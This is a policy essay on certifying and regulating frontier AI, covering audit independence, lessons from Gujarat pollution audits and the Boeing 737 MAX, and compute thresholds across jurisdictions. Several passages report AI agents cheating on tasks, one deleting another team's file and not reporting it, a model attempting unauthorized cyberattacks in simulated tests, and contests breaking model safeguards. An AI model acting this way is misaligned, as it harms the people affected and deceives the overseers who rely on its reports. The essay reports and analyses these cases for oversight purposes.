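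But realistic tests can be dangerous, as the break-ins showed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) used language models to simulate every part of the environment, so nothing the tested model did could affect a real system. This is much safer, but a model may more easily recognize a fully simulated world as a test.

AISI also switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block unauthorized attacks. GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. A law should require developers to report results both with and without such filters. Otherwise, a company could publish only the more favorable result.

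### Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published figures on how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The cheating benchmark in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which each one cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one example, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

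A gap this large is good evidence that the models behave differently in these scenarios, and a regulator could reasonably ask Google to explain it. The average is less useful for proving that a model is safe because, like the 90% mark in China's standard, it can hide a serious weakness. An agent that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also score 0.8%, even if that scenario involved disabling a safety monitor.

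A result for one model also does not apply to the developer's other models. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, about an eighth of the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Any certificate should name the exact version the assessor tested.

Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train models on them. This makes the scores more trustworthy but harder to challenge. If a regulator fined Larkfield over its cheating rate, the company would have a fair claim to see the scenarios. A judge could let the company's outside experts examine them in confidence.

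The skill of the testers also matters. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to try to break models' safeguards. About 2.8% of the attempts worked, but only 1,179 people (26%) succeeded at least once. A developer that hired one contestant at random and relied on their contest results would have had about a 74% chance of getting a clean report. The estimate is rough because contestants put in different amounts of effort, but it is a good reason to require developers to disclose who attacked a model and for how long.

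### Four levels of assurance

One way to handle these differences is to grade the audit itself. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) based on how much an outsider can conclude from an audit and how much the audit still relies on trust. The proposal comes mainly from AVERI, an institute founded by OpenAI's former policy chief and launched in January (Fortune, 2026). METR employees were among the paper's many authors.

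| Level | What the auditor needs | What the audit can support | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some private information, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Conclusions about a particular system over a limited period | Best current practice; proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More private information and less reliance on company statements | A broader view of risks across the company | Proposed near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
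| AAL-3 | Access to the full range of relevant systems and internal processes | Conclusions that take fewer assumptions on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Continuous access and methods that can withstand deception | Ruling out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Depending on the level and subject of the audit, auditors could examine a model's internal workings, its training process, records of computing use and governance documents, and could interview staff. They could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under strict confidentiality agreements.

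METR's October review does not fit neatly on this scale because it covered safeguards across the company, which is broader than a typical AAL-1 audit, but relied entirely on Anthropic's own report. The November assessment, which used extensive internal data, looks closer to AAL-2. Neither could rule out that the company had misled its assessors, and no audit on this scale can yet do so.

The levels would be useful in law because they would stop a company from presenting a brief review as a thorough one. A statute could accept an AAL-1 audit for routine disclosure but require AAL-2 before a developer uses the result in court to show that it took reasonable care. It should not require AAL-3 or AAL-4 until someone has shown how to carry out audits at those levels, since auditors would otherwise have to sign statements they could not support.

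Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. For METR's October finding, one such assumption would be that Anthropic's models are no more capable than they were on July 15. A certificate with that condition would need renewal whenever the company started using a substantially stronger model, even one it never released.

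## What rules and regulators add to a certificate

A certificate means most when someone other than the developer publishes the standard, the assessor does not depend on the developer for its next contract, and a failure has consequences. Of the nine cases in the table, only China's review clearly meets all three conditions, and it mostly tests the content of a chatbot's answers rather than catastrophic risk. Legislators settle some of these matters in statute, and officials settle many of the others when they write rules, approve assessors and decide whether to act on a bad report.

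| Case | Who judges | Standard | Who wrote the standard | Who picks and pays the assessor | What follows failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developer; Attorney General can sue | Developer's own framework | Developer | No assessor required | Fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developer; Attorney General can sue | Developer's own framework | Developer; state office can require more disclosure | No assessor required | Fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
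| Illinois, SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Private auditor; Attorney General can sue | Developer's framework and the act's disclosure duties | Developer and legislature | Developer | Fine for breaking the framework; none for a bad report alone |
| FRONTIER Act, July text, top tier | Licensed verifier (IVO) | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Congress; officials and IVOs would add detail | Developer picks and presumably pays | Advice the developer can decline; emergency order if the risk is imminent |
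| EU AI Act | Developer, then the Commission | State-of-the-art tests; acceptable risk | Legislature and Code of Practice; developer sets its risk tiers | Developer for its own tests; Commission for official ones | Withdrawal request; fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US executive action | Federal officials | Unpublished framework; "diversion risks" | Officials | Government | Nothing under the voluntary tests; export license requirement in June 2026 |
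| S. 2938 | Energy Department | None; the duty is to take part | Not applicable | Government | Risk report; fines only for not taking part |
| China's filing review | Company, then internet regulators | Published pass marks | Standards committee, with companies' help | Company for its own test; government for the official one | No filing number, so no launch |
| METR's October review | METR | Whether the evidence supported Anthropic's claim | METR | Both sides agreed to it; METR relies on donations | Published criticism |

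### Who writes the standard

California and China differ most on who writes the standard. Larkfield AI, the invented company from earlier sections, could rewrite its own limit in California but not China's 90% mark. ARI accuses all three leading developers of weakening or sidestepping their safety promises in the past two years. ARI campaigns for strict rules, but developers do have a reason to loosen their limits, especially when their newest model is about to exceed one.

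An outside standard also makes companies comparable. If Larkfield allows 10 dangerous answers in 100 and a competitor allows 2 in 1,000 on a different test, a customer can't tell from two clean compliance reports which model is safer.

Regulators can set weak standards too. Khan warns that when a body keeps updating its standards, the most technically capable party it deals with can always influence it. In frontier AI, that party is usually a developer. OpenAI's blueprint would have government testers develop some of their methods with the companies they test. Khan proposes using the ordinary process for binding rules, with public comment and a reasoned basis for each change. Companies would still lobby, but outside scientists could object to a proposed limit before it took effect.

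### Fixed tests and expert judgement

China's standard relies on counting results against published pass marks, so a company can work out for itself whether it has met them. METR's review of Anthropic had no pass mark and relied almost entirely on judgement. METR gave its best guess and explained its reasons and doubts.

A fixed test leaves officials less room to favor a company, and anyone with the results can check the verdict. But developers can train a model to do well on it, and it will miss whatever its designers did not think of. An expert can notice such gaps, for example that Larkfield's testers ignored the web browser. But honest experts may disagree, which makes it hard to prove that one of them favored the company.

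Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law, because models and best practices keep changing. Fathom similarly wants one public standard and competing verifiers who improve their methods. This is a good argument against putting tests in a statute, which Congress might not revisit for a decade, but a weaker one against putting them in regulations. The bill, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, already mandates minimum requirements for assessments, which officials could use to set a common test.

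The best arrangement is probably a fixed minimum test followed by expert judgement. Larkfield's model would have to stay below a set rate of dangerous answers before a verifier could consider anything else, and the verifier could still fail it for a danger the test did not cover. Without a common minimum, verifiers may be lenient to win developers' business.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

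Illinois developers choose and pay their auditors, while the European Commission appoints the experts for its official tests. The best evidence on how much this difference matters comes from factories in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year randomized trial with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a large industrial state, and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

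Gujarat had required its most polluting plants to submit yearly audits since 1996. Each plant hired its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure air and water pollution. The regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports, and no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. But many auditors were evidently skipping measurements. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000.

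The trial covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly put about half of them under a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the others under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
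- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for fine-particle air pollution from boilers, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings for that pollutant fell just below the limit, where they would not attract attention.

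The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly for the plants in the new one, so better auditors do not explain the change.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in water, and almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only about 3 percentage points, which could be chance. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that honest reports changed behavior mainly where plants faced a serious penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases when a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when it was less than one and a half times the limit.

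The researchers tested the four parts as one package, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomize its timing. They also warn that the results might fade over time if the people repeating the measurements started colluding with auditors. They tentatively estimate a benefit of $7,300 per plant and a cost of $1,300.

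### How far the Gujarat result applies to AI

Almost the same conflict of interest exists in Illinois. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* summarizes the state's rules on auditors' fees and financial interests, which appear sound as written, as Gujarat's did. An Illinois auditor who writes a harsh report can still lose next year's contract, and no official has to repeat any of the work.

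Repeat measurements are harder to apply to AI. Two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, but a second red team might get more dangerous answers from Larkfield's model because it was more skilled. Results could also differ by chance, since a model that gives dangerous help 7% of the time could easily do so 4 times in one set of 100 conversations and 11 times in another. There is also no sample that can settle whether safeguards are "adequate".

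Repeat checks would therefore suit a compliance audit better than an adequacy assessment. A second auditor could confirm that Larkfield's tests took place, that the logs match the published numbers and that the testers used the version customers received. Bonuses for accuracy should depend only on facts of this kind, because an assessor paid for agreeing with a second expert about catastrophic risk would have an incentive to guess that expert's opinion.

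The other difficulty is a shortage of assessors. In the trial's first year, 42 audit firms were working in the two regions, whereas few organizations can assess the roughly five frontier laboratories that Khan counts in the United States. If three assessors served five developers, each developer would have a one-in-three chance of drawing the most lenient assessor. Random assignment would still help, because a reputation for leniency would not bring an assessor more business.

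A few changes would adapt the scheme to such a small market. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than one year in complex fields where they have to learn a client's affairs, and a frontier developer's internal systems surely qualify. Officials should also repeat some of the tests at every developer, since checking 20% of five companies would mean visiting only one a year. Funding is the easiest part, because New York already charges large developers for the cost of its new office, and a state could collect audit fees in the same way.

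The November revisions to the FRONTIER Act would have the government assign evaluators. That settles who chooses the evaluator, but Duflo and colleagues argue that assignment is not enough if the fee doesn't cover the work. An assigned evaluator with a small budget could still write a long report after very little testing. Khan notes that because there are so few developers, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a private market built from nothing.

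### Delegated certification at Boeing

Anthropic proposed a testing regime in June 2026 modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), according to Khan. The FAA approves new aircraft but lets qualified employees of the manufacturer do much of the checking on its behalf. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how this delegation worked for the 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

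In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the airplane to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before approval, it had delegated 79 of 91. The delegation program was supposed to leave new and safety-critical designs with the FAA. But Boeing decided in 2013 not to emphasize MCAS as a "new function", because it feared higher costs and more certification and training work. One of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA agreed to this.

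The rules did not always require Boeing employees who represented the FAA to report safety concerns to the agency. A Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. Four of the employees representing the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In 2016 another employee raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and bad sensor data, but did not pass them on to the FAA.

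In a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, 39% of respondents said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. FAA managers sometimes overruled the agency's own technical experts and sided with Boeing. In a later draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 49% of respondents did not believe the agency would address safety concerns.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report. A panel of outside experts took a more favorable view of the FAA's process, calling it effective and opposing any attempt to "systematically dismantle" it, according to FreightWaves' *Experts’ review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*. US airlines had only one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, which partly supports the panel's view. But a good record with familiar designs is weak evidence that delegation works for an unfamiliar one. Peter DeFazio,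 the committee's chairman, said the airplane was "compliant and not safe", as Good Morning America reported. An audit can likewise find a frontier AI developer compliant when its system is unsafe.

Aviation has decades of accident data, agreed measurements such as pilots' response times, and a regulator with the final say over every design. Frontier AI has little of this, so delegating safety judgements to developers is riskier than in aviation. Delegation is also harder to avoid, because governments employ few people who could make those judgements.

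As with MCAS, whoever decides that a change to an AI system is minor also decides how much scrutiny the change gets. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would define a "substantial modification", but each developer would set out in its framework how it determines whether it has made one. The EU's exemption from outside tests for similar models also leaves the first decision to the developer. Larkfield could describe a new web browser tool as a small feature, much as Boeing treated MCAS as part of an older system. Officials should decide the close cases themselves before the release.

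Employees also need a way to reach someone outside the company. Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process and send monthly updates to the employee who raised a concern, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An internal process might not have been enough at Boeing, where the 2016 concerns reached colleagues but got no further. Illinois employees can also call the Attorney General's hotline. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

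### Access and the duty to correct faults

METR's October reviewers saw only Anthropic's own report, so they could judge whether the argument was convincing but could not check the records behind it. The EU can demand a model's weights, its source code and the same access as the developer's employees, so its testers could look for evidence the developer had omitted. Illinois falls between the two, since auditors there get unredacted documents, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes, but have no clear right to test a model.

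An assessor's access does not help the regulator unless the assessor reports what it finds. Boeing's employees could see far more than most outside auditors will, yet the FAA did not learn about the simulator test. A law should therefore require assessors to send serious findings directly to the regulator, even when the developer has broken no rule.

Redactions raise a similar problem. Khan proposes that developers file their unredacted reports confidentially with a regulator, and that someone outside the company settle disputes about what the public may see. The FRONTIER Act would allow, but not require, officials to set standards for justifying redactions.

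China's rules and the July text of the FRONTIER Act differ most on what happens after an assessor finds a fault. A Chinese service that fails the official review has to improve before it can launch. Under the FRONTIER Act text, a very large American developer could decline to follow the IVO's advice and keep selling the model. In Illinois, the audit report must recommend improvements if the developer has not substantially complied, according to Levi and colleagues, but the recommendations are not binding.

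The Gujarat results suggest this gap is serious, because plants cleaned up mainly where they expected a severe penalty. A modest fine may not be enough. Boeing paid $12 million in a 2015 settlement over a series of safety and quality problems, most of which occurred while it earned more than $80 billion in gross profit.

A better rule would give the developer a fixed time either to correct the fault or to convince an official that the assessor was wrong. The second option matters more for AI than for factory smoke, because an assessor may well misjudge catastrophic risk. The official should answer in writing, and the developer should have to limit the risk in the meantime.

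### Staff, money and deadlines

China's regulators can handle dozens of filings a month partly because their published test consists of questions and percentages, which trained staff can apply repeatedly. Under the FRONTIER Act, an office that does not yet exist would have 180 days to write three sets of rules, with no budget for the work. Its staff would then have to judge whether each IVO's methods were good enough, which takes much scarcer skills. Without people who have those skills, the office would have to rely on the companies' explanations.

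Rules are often late. Khan points out that the United States still has no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident under a 2022 law on cyberattacks, four years after Congress passed it. The usefulness of a deadline therefore depends on what happens when it is missed. If the testers were slow, S. 2938 could keep a harmless model off the market, while OpenAI's blueprint could allow a dangerous one to be released.

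### Too little discretion and too much

Regulators need some discretion because legislators cannot predict what the next model will be able to do. But weak or captured officials may approve vague frameworks, license friendly assessors or never write the rules, and powerful officials may use an open-ended standard to punish a company or extract a favor. The FAA's managers came close to the first failure when they overruled their own experts. The June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic raised fears of the second, because the Commerce Department published no standard for lifting them.

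Reducing developers' influence over assessors can increase officials' influence, as when the government assigns the assessors. The FRONTIER Act would concentrate power further, because the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary who licenses IVOs and would also issue the emergency orders. An IVO that feared for its license might hesitate to contradict the Secretary. Giving IVOs written reasons and an appeal before revoking their licenses would help.

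| Safeguard | Against weak or captured officials | Against arbitrary officials |
|---|---|---|
| Written findings | They must explain why they accepted a framework or ignored a bad report | They must name the standard and the evidence behind an order |
| Deadlines | They cannot postpone a required decision forever | Their orders expire unless they justify them again |
| Court review | Helps mainly when the law requires a decision | Lets the developer challenge an order |
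| Publication | Outsiders can spot lenient assessors and missing rules | Competitors can see whether officials treat companies alike |

Court review favors developers more than the other safeguards do. A developer that loses sales has a clear injury to sue over and can afford good lawyers. People whom a model might harm usually cannot make an agency restrict it, because American courts rarely review a decision not to enforce a law, following the presumption against such review in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). A statute that relies only on courts to check officials will therefore restrain strict officials more than lax ones.

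Firm duties and deadlines partly correct this. US law lets a court order an agency to take a required action that it has unreasonably delayed, so it matters whether a statute requires officials to write a rule ("shall") or only permits them to ("may"). The FRONTIER Act requires its 180-day rules, so somebody with standing could sue if they never appeared. New York's office may adopt rules "as needed", so a court would probably not force it to adopt any.

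Written findings should cover decisions not to act as well as orders. If an IVO reported that Larkfield's safeguards were inadequate and the Under Secretary took no action, a short public explanation would let Congress and outside experts judge whether the reason was good. Officials could still withhold the attack methods. In an emergency, they could restrict the model first and explain a few days later, as long as the restriction lapsed if no explanation followed.

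## How duties vary with developer size and risk

Most frontier AI laws use training compute to decide which developers they cover, and several use a financial measure to decide how much to require of each. Both are easy to calculate, but neither tracks danger closely, so a developer with the full set of duties under EU law can have very few under California law. Recent proposals would use a model's measured ability, which tracks danger more closely but is much harder to determine.

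### What each measure stands for

| Measure | What it stands for | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | How capable the model is | Better methods get the same ability from less compute |
| Revenue | Whether the company can afford to comply | Misses a laboratory that spends heavily and sells little |
| Development spending | The scale of the company's AI work | Counts wasted money, and sometimes money spent on safety |
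| Number of users | How many people a fault could reach | One malicious user can be enough, and an internal model has no customers |
| Tested capability | What the model can actually do | Depends on the testers' skill, and comes only after training |
| Type of use | How much harm a bad answer does in that setting | A general chatbot has no fixed use |

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, counts money spent on AI security and evaluation as development spending. A developer just below the $1 billion spending threshold could therefore move into a tier with heavier duties by hiring more red-teamers. Excluding safety costs would fix this, but it would also give companies a reason to relabel ordinary engineering as safety work.

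Revenue tests also differ in how quickly they cover a growing company. California uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose sales rise sharply in February does not become a large developer until the following January. The FRONTIER Act would recalculate revenue on the first day of every month, using the previous 36 months.

Compute thresholds are also hard to apply when one company modifies another's model. The FRONTIER Act adds the compute used for the original training run to that of any later fine-tuning. Read literally, the bill could make a startup a frontier developer for briefly fine-tuning an open model, because the original compute would count toward the startup's total. A court might decide that the startup had not "trained" the model, but the bill would be clearer if it set a minimum for the startup's own share of the compute.

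Basing duties on tested capability avoids these problems, but test results depend partly on chance. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an OpenAI model before release on a simulated company network with 32 stages. The model succeeded in two of ten attempts at an attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, according to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026). With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 56%. If a law imposed heavier duties at a 25% success rate, regulators could not tell from this result whether those duties applied.

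### Three developers under three laws

Three hypothetical developers, A, B and C, offer their models in Europe and the United States. A trained its model with 3 × 10^25 operations, and B and C each used 2 × 10^26. B has annual revenue of $200 million and has spent $3 billion on AI over three years, while C has annual revenue of $50 billion and has spent $30 billion over the same period. The table assumes that B's and C's revenue has been steady.

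| Developer | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Covered, unless it shows that its model is an exception | Not covered | Not covered |
| B | Covered | Frontier developer (lower tier) | Large frontier developer (middle tier) |
| C | Covered | Large frontier developer (upper tier) | Very large frontier developer (top tier) |

A's revenue does not matter. Even if it were the richest company in the world, its model would fall below both American compute thresholds.

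B is the hard case. Its revenue is 40% of California's $500 million threshold, so SB 53 does not require it to publish a safety framework, and the act's fines do not apply to it. The federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require B to have a framework and a yearly audit, because its spending is three times the bill's $1 billion threshold and its three-year revenue of $600 million exceeds the $50 million minimum. B used exactly as much training compute as C, so there is no obvious reason to think its model is less dangerous than C's.

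The federal test can still place a developer that spends heavily in the lowest tier, because reaching a higher tier requires meeting both the revenue and the spending thresholds. If B had kept its model in-house and sold almost nothing, it would have dropped to the lowest tier despite spending $3 billion. Removing the revenue condition from the middle tier would solve this, since a company that can spend $1 billion on AI can afford an auditor.

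The EU places the same basic duties on all three developers and adjusts for size mainly through its fines. The maximum fine for C would be about $1.5 billion, or 3% of its yearly turnover. For B it would be €15 million, because 3% of B's turnover is less than that. This is more than 7% of B's turnover, so the maximum fine is proportionally heavier for the smaller company.

### Cheaper training, distillation and computation after training

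How long a compute threshold stays useful depends on how quickly training methods improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated from models dating from 2012 to 2023 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If that pace holds, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need 10^25 in about 27 months (3.3 halvings). Another developer could then match today's frontier models without coming under California's law.

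In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on a hard mathematics exam. By the usual estimation method, the model R1 was built on was trained with around 3 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the EU's compute threshold and a thirtieth of California's.

Distillation, in which developers train one model on another's answers, makes it even cheaper to follow the leading developers. DeepSeek trained a much smaller model on about 800,000 examples, mostly produced with R1, and the smaller model solved 72.6% of the problems on the same exam. A model of the same size that was instead trained with lengthy reinforcement learning solved 47%. New York's legislators included a clause on distilled models in the 2025 text of the RAISE Act but later removed it.

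SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act also exclude the computation a finished model uses to work on a question, although they count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In December 2024, the organization behind the ARC-AGI puzzle test reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on a limited budget and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. A customer with enough money may therefore get noticeably more out of a model than its training total suggests.

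These results concern language prediction, mathematics and puzzles, so they do not prove that the compute needed to help with biological weapons falls at the same rate. They do suggest that a compute threshold works best for the first model to gain a dangerous ability, which will probably come from a leading developer and use enough compute that the threshold covers it. Models that reach the same ability a year or two later with less compute are likely to fall below the threshold.

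### South Korea: a threshold set by decree

South Korea's AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024 and in force since January 22, 2026, left the compute threshold for its safety duties to a presidential decree, according to Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*. The Ministry of Science and ICT published a draft decree in September 2025 after more than 70 rounds of consultation, according to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* (2025). The draft set the threshold at 10^26 operations and let the minister add criteria by public notice.

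The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) justifies its compute threshold mostly by comparison with overseas rules, noting that the EU uses 10^25 and California 10^26. It also cites technical progress. According to CSIS, American legislators took their high compute thresholds from President Biden's now-revoked executive order. These thresholds seem to have spread more because governments copied one another than because evidence showed that danger begins at those levels.

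Public comments closed on December 22, 2025. Two days later, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reported that the ministry would keep the decree largely as drafted. The ministry refused to suspend the duties but agreed to suspend fines.

Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) gives the final criteria:

- The system's training used at least 10^26 operations in total.
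- It applies cutting-edge AI technology.
- It is likely to have a widespread and significant impact on fundamental rights.

A system must meet all three criteria, according to Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*. The second criterion could exempt a dangerous model from the law as the model ages. A developer might argue that its year-old model is no longer cutting-edge, although the model can still do everything it could do at launch.

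The safety duties fall on whoever trained the model, including foreign companies whose systems affect Korean users. A company that substantially modifies someone else's model, for example by fine-tuning it in a way that changes its risks, can also become responsible. Systems used only for national defense or security are exempt.

A covered developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The details come largely from ministry guidelines, which are not legally binding. Under the guidelines, as Eichen describes them, developers should look for risks through red-teaming, research and past incidents, and update the assessment every quarter. The assessors must be independent of the development, business and marketing teams. After adding a safeguard, the developer must reassess the risk to confirm that the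 safeguard works.

Developers must report a safety incident to the ministry within 24 hours of learning of it, a much shorter deadline than the general ones in the US state laws. They must also send the ministry documents on their safety measures within three months of determining that a model meets the criteria, and again within a month if a modification raises the risk. The published accounts of these duties do not mention a pass mark or a requirement for approval before release.

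South Korea's penalties for violating its AI safety rules are tiny. The maximum fine is 30 million won ($20,300), and officials can impose it only if a company ignores an order to correct a violation (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). A developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue earns that much in about 13 seconds.

For at least the first year, the ministry will not normally impose even these fines. It has also put off investigations, except in cases such as loss of life or serious human rights violations, and may extend the grace period. Eichen warns companies that the ministry can still issue corrective orders. But it would have trouble finding a reason to issue one without an investigation.

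It is unclear whether the safety duties have applied to any developer. When the act took effect, the government believed that no model in South Korea or abroad met the criteria. By May 2026, according to CSIS, Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10^26 operations. If those estimates are right, the models meet the first criterion, and whether they are covered depends on the other two, which are vaguer. The same would be true of B and C, while A would be exempt.

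The EU's duties for the most powerful models began in August 2025, so South Korean officials were being generous when they called their country's safety duties a world first. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* criticizes the ministry for using the decree to narrow the law's reach. The criticism is fair about the threshold, because the statute would have allowed a lower one.

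The act uses other measures for other purposes. A foreign company with no office in South Korea must appoint a local representative if it meets any one of three tests, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*:

- at least 1 trillion won ($662 million) in total revenue in the previous year
- at least 10 billion won ($6.6 million) in revenue from AI services in the previous year
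- an average of at least one million Korean users a day over the last three months of the year

It makes sense to base the requirement to appoint a representative on the number of users, because the representative gives officials someone to contact about a popular service. User numbers would be a poor test for the safety duties, because a model can cause harm before it has any users. For example, an unreleased OpenAI model was behind most of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

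A separate set of duties depends on the type of use. CSET's translation of the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) lists "high-impact" uses, including energy, health care, hiring, loans and student assessment in schools. Under the guidelines, a system in many of these fields usually falls outside the category if a qualified person properly reviews its output and makes the final decision. That rule is sensible for a loan application, but no such person reviews a chatbot's answer before it reaches a user who wants help making a pathogen.

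South Korea also has few ways to check developers' claims before a release. By August 2026 its AI Safety Institute had evaluated 42 models, all after release, and Money Today reports that officials have no legal channel for receiving a model in advance. Legislators have started to respond. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, reports that on August 3 Kim Sung-won and nine other lawmakers proposed letting the state designate and manage high-risk models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. Theirs was one of nine bills to amend the AI Basic Act in about six weeks.

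### Who may move a threshold

| Law or bill | Compute threshold | Size test | Who can change the compute threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 | None | Commission, up or down |
| California, New York and Illinois | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million in yearly revenue for the upper tier | State legislature |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Over 10^26 | Revenue and spending, for the upper two tiers | Under Secretary of Commerce, only up |
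| S. 2938 | Over 10^26 | None | Energy Secretary proposes; Congress must approve |
| South Korea | At least 10^26, plus two other criteria | None for the safety duties | Government, by amending the decree |

The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the compute threshold but not lower it, which fits poorly with the bill's instruction to take better algorithms and hardware into account. At least every two years, the Under Secretary would have to decide whether an increase was warranted and publish the reasons on the department's website. An official who concluded that 3 × 10^25 operations were now enough to build a dangerous model could publish that conclusion, but could not extend the law to a developer using that amount of compute.

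There is a reasonable case for allowing increases in the threshold. As compute gets cheaper, more companies will pass 10^26, and many of their models will be well behind the frontier. The experts who drafted the EU's Code of Practice worried about this when they asked the Commission to raise its lower threshold. Companies also want assurance that a new administration will not suddenly extend the law to them.

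The disagreement is partly about the threshold's purpose. A threshold meant to capture only the few most advanced models should rise as the frontier moves, while one meant to control a particular danger should fall as models that pose it become cheaper to build. A model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen remains dangerous even after a competitor releases a more capable one.

One option is to let officials move the threshold either way, with public comments, written reasons and a delay before a lower number takes effect. The bill's existing delay of at least 180 days after publication is suitable. For an unusual case, the EU's power to designate individual models is even better, because officials can cover one dangerous small model without covering every other model of its size. Leaving changes to legislators is usually slower, although South Korea's act was amended twice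 before it took effect (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026).

### Limits based on measured ability

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that AI undergo outside evaluation and safety checks each time it reaches a certain level of ability. OpenAI's Sam Altman and other industry leaders supported pacing development, but President Trump objected that the United States could fall behind China (윤, 2026, *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니*).

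On November 30, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the suggested measure is perplexity, or how well a model predicts text, and it came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

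Perplexity can be read as the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between when it guesses the next piece of text. If a model typically gives the correct next piece a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. If training raises that probability to one in four, perplexity falls to 4, so lower is better. Developers can calculate it with little effort while a model is still training, which is an advantage over a month of red-teaming. It also reflects improvements in methods, so a developer that reached the same score with a tenth of the compute would meet the same limit.

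Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for success.

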